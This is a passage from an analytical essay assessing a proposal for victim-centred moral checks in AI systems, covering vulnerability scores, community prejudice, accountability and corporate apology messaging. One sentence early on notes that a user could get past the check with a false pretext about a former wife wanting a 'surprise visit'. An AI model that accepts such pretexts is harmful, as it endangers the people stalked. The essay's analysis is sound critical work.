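The example supports the main argument for the victim-centred rule, since the check covered a harm that nobody had listed. But Varshney reports no test of how often a machine would identify the right victim. An auditor can also easily check whether a machine followed a list, while a user might get past the victim-centred check by claiming that his former wife wants a surprise visit. Developers could ban the worst harms outright in a short list and use the victim-centred check for everything else.

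### Overlooked and invented victims

A machine that copied human judgement would miss the victims that people miss. Moral typecasting suggests that these are often people who seem tough, powerful or guilty. Suppose a woman asks the assistant to find her former husband's street. If observers gave him a vulnerability of 0.3, the check would score her request at 0.21 instead of 0.56, although she might be just as violent.

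People may also overlook losses that are spread thinly. A scheme that takes a few pence from each of a million customers has no obvious individual victim. Varshney recommends that policies name a specific vulnerable party and avoid abstractions. This would help the former wife but would make the million customers easier to overlook.

The opposite error, inventing a victim, comes from dyadic completion. A machine that had copied respectable opinion in 1890 might have treated masturbation as a threat to public health. Developers could guard against this by requiring the check to identify who would suffer, how, and what evidence would show it. If the check identifies only unspecified harm to society, the machine should not refuse on that ground. This requirement would sometimes exclude spiritual harms that believers take seriously, so adopting it also means taking a side in a moral dispute.

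### Scores from a community

Liberals and conservatives disagree about how vulnerable particular groups are, so a machine needs a way to choose between their scores. Varshney proposes taking scores from the community concerned, either by surveying its members or by asking a language model to answer as they would. He argues that a worldwide average would combine the scores of, for example, young technology enthusiasts in Tokyo and a farming community in Peru, producing a "ghost model" that describes nobody.

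This is good advice for predicting reactions, since an accurate forecast of a prejudiced town's reactions has to include the prejudice. But reproducing that prejudice is a defect in a machine meant to find victims. Suppose that the majority in a town gives a minority group a vulnerability of 0.3, while the group's own members give it 0.8. If an official deliberately mistreats one of them, with 0.9 for intention and 0.8 for harm, the wrongness is 0.22 on the majority's figure and 0.58 on the minority's. A machine that objects to anything above 0.4 would object if it used the minority's figure, but the majority's prejudice would keep it from objecting if it used theirs.

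Bigman and Gray cite research showing that people who see other races as less able to feel are more prejudiced, and note that people have denied others full moral status because of such perceptions. A machine that relied on the low scores would then protect the group least in the places where it faces the most prejudice.

Varshney acknowledges that language models lean towards Western perspectives and show biases for and against groups when prompted to answer as group members. He would measure the group biases and include them in the calculation. He also suggests collecting separate scores from the people a policy affects, the people who carry it out and the public who will judge it. That would at least reveal the disagreement in the town, but his formula doesn't determine whose score to follow. If the scores come from personas, the minority's 0.8 might also be a model's stereotype of what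 members of the minority think.

A reasonable reply is that written scores are easier to challenge than an official's private intuition. A residents' group whose members are scored at 0.3 can ask where the number came from and bring evidence that it is wrong. But this works only if the developer publishes the scores and somebody has the power to change them. The evidence should also be about what happens to people, such as how often they are assaulted or lose their homes, because another opinion poll could confirm the prejudice.

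### Accountable people and careful apologies

Varshney thinks observers easily cast an AI system as a villain, because it seems able to act but unable to suffer. Since they can't meaningfully punish or forgive it, they look for a person to hold responsible. He recommends naming this person in advance, partly because people blame each member of a large group less.

The evidence on where the blame would otherwise go is mixed. Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, but *Hiding Behind Machines* raises the possibility that using an artificial agent helps people evade punishment. Naming a responsible person makes evasion harder only if that person can control the system. A manager who has to approve 4,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has about seven seconds for each. Making her accountable would give the public someone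 to blame and draw attention away from the people who designed the process.

The proposal about messages is more troubling. After a failure, Varshney wants the developer to acknowledge the harm, attribute it to the system's constraints instead of hidden intentions, and describe the machine's agency as limited. Before any failure, he recommends fixed safeguards and openness about what the machine can't do. These messages can correct a real mistake. In the car accidents that Hidalgo and colleagues described, including one where a tree falls in front of the car, participants saw more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver.

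A company's message about a machine can reduce blame without preventing any injuries. Zhang and colleagues warn that a communications team could redescribe a machine to deflect or manipulate public opinion. If a company released a product before testing it properly, an apology that covers only technical constraints is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. In the apology, the company should also name the decision that led to the failure and explain what it has changed, so that outsiders can check whether the number of injuries falls.

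The messages might not even reduce blame. The simplified equations that Zhang and colleagues estimated, where W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, all from 0 to 1, are:

- for a machine with high agency, W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- for a machine with low agency, W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

For an accident with extreme harm (H = 1) and slight perceived intention (I = 0.2), the equations give the high-agency machine a wrongness of 0.52. If a message makes the machine seem low in agency and also removes all perceived intention, wrongness rises to 0.58, because people judge a low-agency machine more by the damage. For a machine that seems to have acted fully on purpose, the same message would lower wrongness from 0.95 to 0.58. The equations describe how ratings correlate, and the researchers didn't test apologies, so this prediction needs testing before a company relies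 on such messages.

### Agreement and authority

The best argument for copying human judgement is that designers may otherwise impose their own principles on people who never agreed to them. A machine that follows familiar standards is also easier to predict. The case for copying is strongest where people broadly agree and know the facts, as they do about hurting a child for fun. It is weaker where a judgement depends on a false belief about who can suffer, since the people who hold that belief might reject the judgement if they learned the belief was false.

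A machine built to give the kind of moral advice people expect will not necessarily earn their trust. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, but distrust utilitarian advisers.

Developers can still use human reactions as a reason to recheck a decision. If the bank's software approves a letter that most customers would call cruel, the bank should find out why. Their disapproval may point to a harm that the software missed, or it may reflect only a dislike of automated letters. Approval deserves less weight when the victim is easy to overlook. If the check finds the widow, the bank should rewrite the letter even if a customer survey predicts no complaints.
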